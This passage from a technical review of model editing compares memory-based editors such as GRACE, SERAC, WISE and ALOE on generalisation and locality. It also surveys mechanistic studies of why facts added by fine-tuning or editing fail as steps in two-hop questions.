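| Closer than that, and the nearest entry has the same answer | Expand that entry's radius by the initial radius |
| Closer than that, but the nearest entry has a different answer | Add an entry, and set both radii to half the distance between the two keys |

The editor also needs a rule for which token supplies the key and which one receives the value. In models that generate text, GRACE is designed to use the last token of the prompt, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome leaves the state at "Tower" unchanged, and that state still encodes Paris as the location. The last token has already attended to the whole prompt, so the key mixes the subject with the relation and the wording.

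The new answer also appears late, which leaves few layers for a second lookup. In GPT-2 XL, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited the 36th of 48 layers. They acknowledge that GRACE does not update the implications of an edit. For example, changing the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last one.

### When no radius works

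As an invented example, suppose GRACE has stored "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with the answer Rome. Three paraphrases have states at distances 3, 6 and 9 from the key. Two questions about other relations, the tower's height and its opening year, are at distances 4 and 7.

| Radius | Paraphrases that match (of 3) | Other questions that match by mistake (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
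| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |

No radius admits all three paraphrases and excludes both other questions, because at least one of those questions is closer than the farthest paraphrase. A small radius gives good locality (unrelated answers stay the same) but poor generalisation (rewordings fail), and a large one does the reverse. If another representation put the paraphrases at 1, 2 and 3 and the other questions at 6 and 8, any radius between 3 and 6 would separate them.

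A measure called AUC summarizes this ordering and doesn't depend on a radius. It is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase is closer to the key than a randomly chosen question that should not match. In the example, the paraphrase is closer in three of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

GRACE's rule for conflicting answers can shrink an entry's radius too far. Suppose the initial radius is 10, so the entry matches all five questions, and someone then corrects the answer to the question at distance 4. Because the two answers differ, GRACE cuts both radii to 2, and the original entry no longer matches even the nearest paraphrase.

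This seems to happen in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tested GRACE on Llama 2 7B with ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions and their rewordings. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 0.93 on the trained questions, 0.08 on rewordings and 1.00 on locality. Generalisation stayed low at initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 because the radii shrank rapidly as conflicts accumulated. They also argue that the last token's state is a poor measure of a question's meaning in models of this type.

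The original results look better partly because they came from a different kind of model. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested rewordings on a small T5 model, whose encoder reads the whole question in both directions. The 1,000 edits in that test (five phrasings of each of 200 questions) needed only 137 keys, and accuracy on held-out phrasings rose as edits accumulated. Their GPT-2 XL test, which corrected false sentences in biographies, included no rewordings and needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits.

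### SERAC and WISE

An editor can also learn when an edit applies instead of relying on a radius. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores edits as text. A trained scope classifier estimates the probability that each edit applies to a new input. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using both that edit and the question. Otherwise the original model answers. SERAC doesn't use the original model's hidden states, so the same trained editor works with T5 models of different sizes.

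Mitchell and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. One turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and measures the distance between them, while the other reads both texts together. On a hard set of questions, which included implied facts and similar questions about other subjects, reading them together raised the success rate from 92.1% to 98.3% and cut unwanted changes from 2.9% to 0.9%. On a fact-checking task, it cut unwanted changes from 24.7% to 7.4%. Many claims in that task differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths, and a single vector for each text may not preserve the difference. Any editor that condenses a prompt into a key could have the same problem.

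WISE stores edits in weights again, but in a copy. It duplicates the second MLP matrix W of a late layer (layer 27 of 32 in Llama 2 7B) and trains only the copy W′. For each input x, it calculates how much the copy would change the layer's output:

Δ(x) = ‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖

Here a(x) is the vector that enters the matrix. The layer uses W′ if Δ(x) is larger than the smallest value recorded for any stored edit, and W otherwise. A routing term in the training loss pushes Δ above 20 for edit prompts and below 5 for unrelated text. *MEMOIR* (2025) describes a related design in which each edit changes only some columns of an added matrix, and the input determines which columns are active.

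After the same 1,000 ZsRE edits, WISE scored 0.77 on trained questions, 0.72 on rewordings and 1.00 on locality. Without the routing term, the scores were 0.84, 0.79 and 0.72, so WISE also has a trade-off, though a much milder one than GRACE's. However, the locality questions were easy. For example, one edit concerned the continent of Berkner Island, and the control question was who gets the golden boot in a tie.

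Unlike GRACE, which is tied to the last token, WISE can also act on other tokens through its copied matrix. But only four layers follow the one it edits, so the model has little chance to use the new fact as a step towards another answer.

### ALOE separates the address from the write

In WISE, the difference W′ − W determines both which inputs receive an edit and what they receive. ALOE, the gated editor by Li and colleagues, keeps these apart, with an address vᵢ and a write direction uᵢ for each edit i. The edited MLP matrix computes

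F(h) = Wh + Σ gᵢ(h) uᵢ, with gᵢ(h) = φ(αᵢ(vᵢ · h/‖h‖ − τᵢ))

The gate gᵢ is close to 1 when the direction of the state h matches the address and 0 when it does not. The threshold τᵢ sets how close the match must be, and αᵢ sets how sharply the gate opens. The function φ is a sigmoid with outputs below 0.001 set to zero. With α = 20 and τ = 0.5, a match of 0.6 gives a gate value of 0.88, a match of 0.4 gives 0.12, and a match of 0.15 gives 0.

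Li and colleagues build these parts in four stages:

1. They train two linear maps to score paraphrases of an edit above unrelated prompts and above same-subject prompts about another relation.
2. They adjust each address using states recorded while the model generates text, since these differ from the states on prewritten prompts.
3. They set each threshold so that, where the states can be separated, the closest wrong state leaves the gate shut and the worst-matching valid state opens it to 0.9.
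4. They fix the gates and fit all the write directions together.

Removing the second stage lowered efficacy (success on the original requests) by 55.0 percentage points. Removing the third lowered efficacy by 24.8 points and locality by 96.5 points.

They tested ALOE on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, with between 839 and 1,301 edits in each run. Efficacy was 0.955–0.999 and locality 0.981–1.000. Generalisation was only 0.217–0.472, as noted earlier, but GRACE's in the same comparison was 0.001–0.086. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with AlphaEdit as an example of a method that changes the weights directly:

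| Benchmark | Measure | ALOE | GRACE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Generalisation | 0.289 | 0.003 | 0.129 |
| CounterFact | Locality | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.838 |
| KnowEdit | Generalisation | 0.472 | 0.086 | 0.801 |
| KnowEdit | Locality | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ZsRE | Generalisation | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| ZsRE | Locality | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

ALOE generalises far better than GRACE at about the same locality. AlphaEdit does better still on KnowEdit and ZsRE with no loss of locality, so generalisation and locality don't always conflict on these benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, AlphaEdit scored about 0.80–0.90 on rewordings but only 0.33–0.58 on locality.

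### Address failures and write failures

A memory editor can fail on a reworded question in two ways. The stored change may never apply (an address failure), or it may apply but the model still gives the wrong answer (a write failure). These need different remedies because a better stored value cannot help when the question never triggers the edit.

ALOE's gates make it easy to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The gates opened to only 0.057 on average for reworded prompts, so most of the misses were address failures.

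SERAC showed a similar pattern on its hard question set. The classifier recognised 85.5% of the difficult questions that fell within an edit's scope, and the second model answered 98.7% of in-scope questions correctly when given the right edit. In fact-checking, the classifier was right on 90.9% of in-scope claims and the second model on 87.5%, so write failures mattered at least as much as the classifier's errors.

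*EngramEdit* (2026) gives another breakdown of errors, for a memory indexed by short sequences of words rather than by hidden states. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 98.05% of 4,000 held-out paraphrases activated an entry for the right fact, and the edit succeeded on about 97–99% of those. The other 1.95%, which activated no entry for the right fact, accounted for half of all failures.

Routing can also select the wrong stored memory. When WISE kept its edits in several copies of the matrix, it picked the right copy only about 60% of the time after 3,000 edits. Always using the right copy would have raised the average of its three scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

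A match on the prompt may also be lost once the model starts generating an answer. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, ran WISE on GPT-J with 147 CounterFact edits. Of these, 141 were successful by the editing toolkit's own measure, but the model produced the new answer only 66.67% of the time when it generated text freely. Singh attributes the gap to WISE's routing during generation. ALOE's large loss of efficacy without its second stage suggests the same problem.

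Memory editors can also break the format of a model's output. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning about an image before it answers. Only 0.5% of its outputs kept the required reasoning format after GRACE edits, and none did after WISE edits. In one example, GRACE matched the original photo and the model gave the new answer, but in a broken format. With a different photo of the same entity, the key no longer matched and the model gave the old answer. An ordinary locality score would not detect the broken format, because it measures changes on unrelated questions.

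Some methods try to make each edit work for a wider range of hidden states. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) trains each stored edit to work for any state within a fixed distance of the original prompt's state. This should help with paraphrases whose states are close to the original's, but it cannot help with those outside that distance.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

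For a fixed set of distances like those in the invented example, nothing can remove the trade-off. But Li and colleagues' test of their learned addresses suggests that another representation can give a better ordering. On 632 CounterFact edits, they compared each query with 16 keys that had the same subject but the wrong relation. Raw activations gave an AUC of 0.637, not far above guessing, while the learned addresses gave 0.998. The learned addresses also ranked the right key first 85.8% of the time, against 31.2% for raw activations.

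Surprisingly, then, few of ALOE's gates open for rewordings. One likely reason is that a working editor needs much stricter gates than this test required. At the chosen threshold, the learned addresses still accepted 4.2% of the wrong-relation pairs. A model with 839 edits compares every state with 839 addresses, so that error rate would open about 35 gates by mistake. Most addresses belong to other subjects and are easier to reject, but the test threshold would still be too loose. Li and colleagues found that setting the thresholds slightly reduced generalisation, which fits this explanation. Despite its high AUC, ALOE does not yet have both properties.

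In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found that raw hidden states often reflect shared words more than shared meaning. For example, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to its own paraphrase, "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In the second layer, such a misleading prompt was closer than the paraphrase in 46% of cases in a small T5 model, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama 2 7B. Rizwan and colleagues trained a small network, PENME, to pull paraphrases together and push misleading prompts away, which reduced these figures to 6.4%, 2.8% and 0%.

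*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how it compares states. It averages the states of the last part of the prompt and compares only directions, ignoring vector length. It then moves the query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles before deciding whether it matches. HoReN takes only one such step, because repeating it would also draw unrelated inputs towards the stored keys.

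| Editor | Test | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | CounterFact, Llama 2 7B, 2,000 edits | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| PENME, trained on these edits | Same | 0.906 | 0.869 |
| PENME, trained on other edits | Same | 0.818 | 0.871 |
| GRACE | ZsRE, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 edits | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| HoReN | Same | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Much of GRACE's weakness therefore comes from its choice of representation and radius. HoReN reaches 0.93 without learning a new representation. If the paraphrase is closer in 89% of cases in the raw states of Llama 2's second layer, GRACE's generalisation score of 0.002 must be due in large part to its very small radii and to the layer and token it uses.

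PENME's locality is about 13 points lower than GRACE's, and Rizwan and colleagues found that raising the threshold still improved generalisation but reduced locality. They also found that new paraphrases tended to be farther from the key than those in training, while new misleading prompts tended to be closer. A threshold that separates the training examples perfectly may therefore fail on new ones.

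*TANSAR* (2026) shows how much a learned key could help under ideal conditions. It simulated hidden states for 2,000 facts and added increasing amounts of variation to represent differences in wording. Keys taken directly from the states found the right fact 74.4% of the time with no variation and 1.1% with a moderate amount. With a learned map, accuracy stayed at nearly 100% on held-out paraphrases. But the simulation added the wording to the fact as a separate component, which may make the wording easier to remove than in a real model.

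A high score on rewordings is also weak evidence of where the model represents the new fact. In its main tests, PENME stores the answer as text and returns it when the key matches, so no hidden state needs to represent Rome. To answer the prompt about the river, PENME would need a separate entry for that prompt or a step that passes the stored fact back to the model.

Most of these tests also leave out the hardest questions for a memory editor, those about the same subject but a different relation. PENME's misleading prompts keep the relation and change the subject, and Fang and colleagues describe ZsRE's control questions as well separated from the edits. Neither test measures whether an edit about the tower's city also matches a question about its height.

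Singh argues more broadly that common benchmarks cannot reward an editor for deciding that no edit applies. For 1,689 questions from three datasets, he tried every action available to his own editor, INLAY: returning the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text, or ignoring the edits. Ignoring the edits was never the only action that worked, so a fixed rule that always used an edit did as well as a perfect choice for each question. When he removed the relevant edit from memory for half the questions, a perfect choice gained 4.2 percentage points. His argument applies to the questions that ask for an edited fact. CounterFact's separate control prompts penalise an edit that applies too broadly, but they change the subject rather than the relation.

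INLAY takes its keys from a sentence encoder, a separate model trained to place paraphrases close together. Singh reports that INLAY's main weakness is still questions about the same subject with a different relation. On RippleEdits, which includes such questions, INLAY scored 28.7% with Qwen2.5 7B, while retrieving the edits and putting them in the prompt scored 43.8%. A key that handles paraphrases well may still fail to separate two facts about the same entity, a problem ALOE addresses directly by training against same-subject prompts.

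## Why a fact the model can state fails as a step in a longer question

When a memory editor supplies its answer at the end of a prompt, the model has few layers left to reason from it. Models that learn a fact through changed weights have a similar problem, as their low scores on MQUAKE's multi-hop questions showed. Researchers have since examined the internals of fine-tuned and edited models to find which part of the process fails.

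### What a two-hop question needs

Suppose an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the prompt is "The river that runs through the city of the Eiffel Tower is the". The model has to get from the tower to Rome (the first hop) and from Rome to the Tiber (the second hop). The hidden state that represents Rome, the bridge entity, must appear early enough and in a form that later layers can use. A state that makes the model likely to output the word "Rome" doesn't necessarily activate the model's stored facts about Rome.

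Here the edited fact supplies the first hop, but an edit can also supply the second. Suppose the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but someone edits it to give Paris a new mayor. For the prompt "The mayor of the city of the Eiffel Tower is", the edit's new object, the mayor, is the answer, and its subject, Paris, is the bridge.

The subject-token route should be able to supply a bridge early enough, but it should have trouble when the question doesn't name the subject. The last-token route should supply a bridge too late, but it could still produce the new mayor, because information about Paris may have reached the last token by then.

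### Early layers for the first hop, late layers for the second

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) provide the most direct evidence for this split in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on invented facts that it could combine with what it had already learned. In one dataset, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". In a second, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

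They divide the parts of the network involved into three groups, which together form an "extractive structure". Informative components hold the new fact as a weight change. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that triggers the change, and downstream components turn the result into the final answer. To find the informative ones, they take a component C (one MLP or attention head at one token) and estimate how much its fine-tuned weights alone would help:

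I(C) = R[W(C) ← W′(C)] − R

Here R is a score for the right answer, such as its log-probability, and W(C) and W′(C) are the component's original and fine-tuned weights. This resembles dynamic weight grafting with a single component at a single token, but Feng and colleagues used a linear approximation instead of running every graft.

When the new fact supplied the first hop, the informative components were early and middle MLPs at both tokens of the person's name, "John" and "Doe". When it supplied the second hop, they were mainly late MLPs at the last token, with a contribution from late attention heads. Fine-tuning can therefore write facts into both sets of components, and which set is useful depends on the question.

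Feng and colleagues tested this by keeping some layers at their original weights during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among all the answers in the test set, where 0 is best.

| Layers kept at their original weights | New fact supplies the first hop | New fact supplies the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
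| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the trained facts perfectly in the first three rows, so recall alone doesn't show which longer questions a fact will support. Freezing the first 24 layers improved the results for second-hop facts, presumably because it forced the late layers to store the whole fact. For this reason, Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts throughout the network. Their results also qualify the finding by Hase and colleagues that localization is little help in choosing where to edit, because that finding rested mainly on success with the trained prompt.

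These ranks probably make two-hop reasoning look easier than it is. The candidates were all possible final answers, so a model that would have output "Tokyo" when asked for the language could still score perfectly by ranking Japanese above the other languages. The models also generalised only at certain learning rates.

AlphaEdit writes new facts only in early MLPs, under a key taken from the subject's name. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) compares it on MQUAKE with LoRA fine-tuning on each fact and six paraphrases, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

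| Test | Fine-tuning | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact comes first, so its object is the bridge | 30% | 46–53% |
| Last fact edited, so the new object is the answer and its subject is never named | 81–89% | 2–12% |
| Same relation of other subjects left unchanged | 26–42% | 93–99% |

The methods have opposite strengths and weaknesses, as expected from the two routes. On a smaller set of questions where only the first fact was edited, AlphaEdit scored 30–58%, so its advantage there is less certain than its failure in the second row. AlphaEdit fails on unnamed subjects because no token in the prompt produces the right key in the edited layers. By the time the model identifies the entity being described, the computation has passed those layers.

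Fine-tuning's high score in the second row overstates its success, because the fine-tuned models also changed most of their answers about the same relation for other subjects. A model that has learned to name the new mayor whenever a question asks for a mayor will get these two-hop questions right without identifying Paris.

### Repeating a ROME edit in several layers

If a fact needs to be at different layers depending on its position in the question, writing it at several layers should help. He et al. tried this with ROME in GPT-J, on 240 MQUAKE questions where the edited fact was the first step and 359 where it was the second.

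| Edited layers | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The single-layer results show the same split as the freezing experiment, though the rise for second-hop facts is small. Part of the decline for first-hop facts occurs because late edits generalise poorly, as described earlier.

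Repeating the edit helped only when the edited fact came second. He and colleagues attribute the gain to more possible routes from one fact to the next. But the new object is the right answer to all of these questions, so anything that makes the model output it more often raises the score. Like the five-layer edit, the six-layer edit changed most answers about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact, and it made the model's text much more repetitive. The model also answered the unedited first hop correctly only 50.1% of the time, down from 74.9% with an edit at layer 5 alone. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the edit being too strong.

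An overly strong edit also does harm when its object is the bridge, because the model may give the bridge as its final answer. When He and colleagues removed the bridge from the possible outputs, the model edited at layer 5 answered 121 questions correctly, up from 85. The same rule raised the unedited model's count only from 121 to 125. So the edited model could often complete the second hop, but it ranked the bridge above the correct answer.

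### Moving an entity's state to another layer

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, asked whether a fine-tuned model already contains what it needs to answer a two-hop question. They used LoRA to teach models 1,000 facts at a time from a biomedical database. In one example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" Both facts were new to the model, whereas in Feng and colleagues' experiments the model already knew one of them.

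Self-patching runs the question once and saves the hidden state of the named entity ("embryo") at a source layer. It then reruns the question, replaces the entity's state at a target layer with the saved one, and lets the model finish. A state saved from a layer later than the target passes through the layers between them a second time, while one saved from an earlier layer skips them. No information comes from outside the model, so a correct answer suggests that the model already had useful information in a layer where the rest of the computation could not use it.

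| Model | Recall of trained facts | Two-hop questions | With the best layer pair | With an unrelated entity's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | not tested |

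On facts about academic papers and authors, patching raised the score from 5–8% to 18–31%.

The patched scores are an upper limit, because Dai and colleagues counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5 3B, that allows 1,296 attempts per question. The control with an unrelated entity used the same layer for source and target, so it had only 36 attempts. A control with as many attempts might have recovered more questions, so the gap between the last two columns probably overstates the effect.

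Three other results are harder to explain by luck. The layer pairs that worked best were concentrated where the source layer was early or late and the target layer was in the middle. Taking the entity's state from the training question instead of the two-hop question gave a similar map of effective layer pairs (a correlation of 0.80). Recovery also depended on which tokens were patched. Among Qwen2.5 7B models that had memorised their facts but never answered the two-hop question, patching the entity's tokens gave a recovery score of 0.64, against 0.40 at the end marker, about 0.20 at the words for either relation and 0.14 at a random token.

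Some of the failures may have little to do with layers. When Dai and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to write out both steps, it answered 39.0% of the questions correctly, even though it could state nearly all the individual facts. They counted any output without the requested "Answer:" label as wrong, which may explain part of the low score.

To track this over time, Dai and colleagues also trained each model on the facts behind a single question. With LoRA, the models memorised the facts after about 10 epochs, and roughly a third could answer the two-hop question by epoch 30. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, patching between some pair of different layers already produced the right answer at the moment of memorisation in 73% of Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63% of Qwen2.5 7B runs. Without patching, only 12% and 5% answered correctly at that point. Effective pairs also appeared in the runs that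 failed, but those models never learned to answer without patching. Dai and colleagues suggest that once the model can state a fact, the loss is too small to make the fact usable in more layers, which fits the earlier account of next-token training.

Other questions ask which item two entities have in common. These need no bridge, and the answer is an object the model has already learned to output. Without patching, models answered 77–87% of these questions correctly on the biomedical data.

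### What the second hop reads

Shi tested models on 213 MQUAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first and the model is likely to know the second, such as a question about the head of state of a person's new country. Before editing, the models answered 51–54% of these questions correctly with the original facts. After fine-tuning on the new fact, they recalled it almost perfectly but answered only 30% of the questions correctly.

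To find out when the second hop uses the bridge, Shi replaced one hidden state in an unedited model. In "the city of the Eiffel Tower", for example, the relation comes before the name, so the state at "Tower" can represent the city. Shi replaced the state at the end of such descriptions with the state at the bridge's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Paris".

| Model | No replacement | Best replacement | Bridge named in the prompt | Layers where replacement works well |
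|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

In later layers, the replacement gradually stopped helping. In a second test, Shi measured how long the rest of the prompt kept using the bridge by blocking attention to it from a given layer upwards, on chains the model normally answered correctly. The models kept at least 90% of their correct answers when the block began at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, layer 18 in Llama 3 and layer 26 in Qwen3. Shi calls the layers where later tokens use the bridge the reading window. Attention to the bridge isn't the only path to the answer, because blocking it from the early layers upwards removed only 40–48% of the correct answers. The models may have obtained the rest from other tokens or from shortcuts.

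Shi then checked whether fine-tuning had put the new entity there. Let h be the state at the bridge position in the test question and e the original model's state when it reads the new entity's name. The distance between them is

d = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

which is 0 if the states are identical. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. Training on additional questions that use the new fact, a method called CaKE, gave 0.82. The share of questions in which the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose only from 23% to 38%. So the fine-tuned model could state the new fact, but at the point where the second hop looks for a bridge, it usually still had something closer to the old one.

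Two kinds of error fit this account. In the first, the model outputs the new bridge instead of the final answer. After an edit changed the country of origin of the band The Fireballs to England, the fine-tuned model answered "England" when asked for that country's head of state. Such outputs made up 25–56% of the errors after fine-tuning or CaKE. In the second, the model reasons from the old fact. After an edit moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, the fine-tuned model gave the capital of gelato's country as Rome.

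Replacing the bridge's state in the fine-tuned model with the state for the new entity restored much of the lost ability. In Qwen2.5, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% across the training methods tested. It reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

This is strong evidence that the second hop still works after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about what the fine-tuned model had stored, because the replacement effectively supplies the answer to the first hop. The repair was also incomplete. The same replacement in unedited models gave 57–68%, so fine-tuning had either damaged the second hop somewhat or left the last token too likely to output the new object.

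The bridge's state also predicted which questions a model would get right. In fine-tuned models whose training had not targeted this state, accuracy was 36–45% when the state was closer to the new entity in most of the window and 14–24% otherwise. Across 18 training methods and variants in Qwen2.5, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.95. AlphaEdit fits the pattern, with the state closer to the new entity in 68% of the window. But even when the state was closer to the new entity in most of the window, models got more than half of the questions wrong, so this measure doesn't capture everything the second hop requires.

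### An entity as an output and as an input

Timing alone doesn't explain why two new facts are hard to combine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, along with worked two-hop questions about other people. The models could state the facts, and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

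Balesni and colleagues then tried to force the facts into a suitable order in Llama 3 by training only layers 0–12 on the first facts and only layers 12–24 on the second. Accuracy stayed near chance, so facts in the wrong order can't be the whole problem. The test isn't perfect, because the staged training also weakened recall of the individual facts. Training only the lower layers also doesn't ensure that the model produces "Hay" at Russ's name, since those layers process the end of the question too.

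The models did much better when one of the facts was already familiar. After learning an invented person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 correctly answered about 20% of questions about that language's creator, release year and similar properties, compared with about 65% when the question named the language. The models were also better at combining two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

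Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a state suited to outputting "Hay", while recalling Hay's birthplace depends on the state the model has when it reads "Hay". Writing out the intermediate step solves this because the model then reads "Hay" as input. They did not test this explanation directly, but Shi's replacement experiment supports it, since the state that worked came from reading the name.

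Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied the mismatch in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts. About 95% of the facts could be used in two-hop training questions, and the remaining 5% appeared only on their own. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions whenever the second fact came from the larger group, even if the first did not, but it never learned to do so when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

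To see what changed when the model began to generalise, they tested whether it represented an entity the same way across facts. They took the bridge entity's state at layer 5 in a two-hop question and replaced it with a state for the same entity from a different fact. For example, if a painter was born in Paris, the state for Paris from that fact should work equally well in a question about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Early in training, these replacements usually made the answer wrong. As they began to work, accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. They worked first for facts used in two-hop training and later for the others. This is a correlation over time, but the timing closely followed the order in which the model learned each kind of question.

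The failures had a different cause, which was that the upper layers had to look up the second fact from the bridge state the lower layers had just produced. When a question names an entity, the lower layers can look up the fact, and the upper layers only need to turn the result into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers' work on single facts was close to a linear transformation, but two-hop questions required more than that. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that both could perform the same lookups, accuracy on the questions that had always failed rose to 84–97%.

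Other experiments with models trained from scratch also show that a fact learned on its own may not work as a second hop. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed chosen facts from the second hop of the training questions. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even though its training questions had used them as the first.

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how much information models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters could store when trained on questions such as "What was Bob's mother's employer?" For the relations between people alone, storing each fact once takes about N·R·log₂N bits, where N is the number of people and R is the number of relations. A transformer cannot send the result of a late lookup back to an earlier layer, so it may need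 a second copy of the facts for the second hop, which would double the total. Memorising every two-hop answer separately would take R times the single-copy total. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, the three totals are about 169,000, 339,000 and 2.9 million bits.

Earlier research estimated that a transformer can store about two bits per parameter, and the results fitted this limit best if the models had learned each fact twice. Tests with held-out facts also suggested this. However, Johnston and colleagues could not find the bridge entity with probes, and their models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, so the estimate is rather rough.

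Pretraining may provide the practice these small models lacked. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use facts as steps when it encounters a consequence of something it already knows. To test this, they invented a rule linking cities to animals. For example, a made-up relation between John Doe and Tokyo implied another between John Doe and a tiger. Models that learned the facts before their consequences, or both together, could later apply the rule to new people. Models that learned all the consequences first did much worse, although they had trained on the same sentences.

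The form of existing knowledge also affects what a model can build on it. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned arbitrary labels to known answers, such as "crab" for Europe. They trained models to pair Paris with "crab" without explaining the rule, then asked about other European places. Across 70 relations and eleven models, the best predictor of success was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's last token before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Recall of the original fact predicted success less well. This is another case in which a model's ability to state a fact is a poor guide to whether it can use that fact, although the task isn't a standard two-hop test.

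### Where the accounts disagree

Dai and colleagues argue that the information is in the wrong layers, because moving the model's own states to other layers is often enough to correct the answer. Shi argues that the fine-tuned bridge doesn't represent the new entity in the layers where it is needed. Both could be right if a usable form appears only near the top of the network, where Shi's measurements stop. But Dai and colleagues also found that moving early states upwards helped, which is hard to explain whether the usable form appears late or is missing. Comparing the states that worked in self-patching with the states the model has when it reads the bridge's name would help to settle this. Tests of training losses based on the two diagnoses don't settle it, since the loss that Dai and colleagues designed improved two-hop answers in their experiments but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning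 in Shi's.

Findings also conflict on whether a model can use new facts in the second position. Zhang and colleagues found that these facts always failed unless the model had been trained to use them there, while Feng and colleagues found that OLMo could use them after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference may come from which layers store the fact. A model trained from scratch can complete the lookup in its lower layers, whereas fine-tuning a pretrained model also changes the late layers, which can respond to a bridge entity that earlier layers have already identified. Feng and colleagues also had the model only rank possible answers, so a general preference for the newly trained names over other outputs would not have lowered its score.

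Ordinary fine-tuning scores almost perfectly on first-hop facts in Feng and colleagues' ranking test, but poorly when Balesni and colleagues or Shi let models generate their answers. The choice of measure probably explains much of this gap, because many of the generated errors are the bridge itself, which the ranking test leaves out. The facts also differed. Feng and colleagues linked invented people only to cities, and those people had no previous home, whereas each MQUAKE edit has to compete with an old fact. Competition from old facts can't be the whole explanation, because the invented people in Balesni and colleagues' study had none either, and the models still answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

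## Training objectives meant to make a new fact usable

Once a model can state a new fact in the trained wording, the ordinary fine-tuning loss is close to zero, but the model often still can't reason from the fact. Researchers have therefore tried other training objectives. Some methods add questions whose answers depend on the new fact. PropMEND trains a second network to modify the weight update. Others set a target for the hidden states partway through a question.

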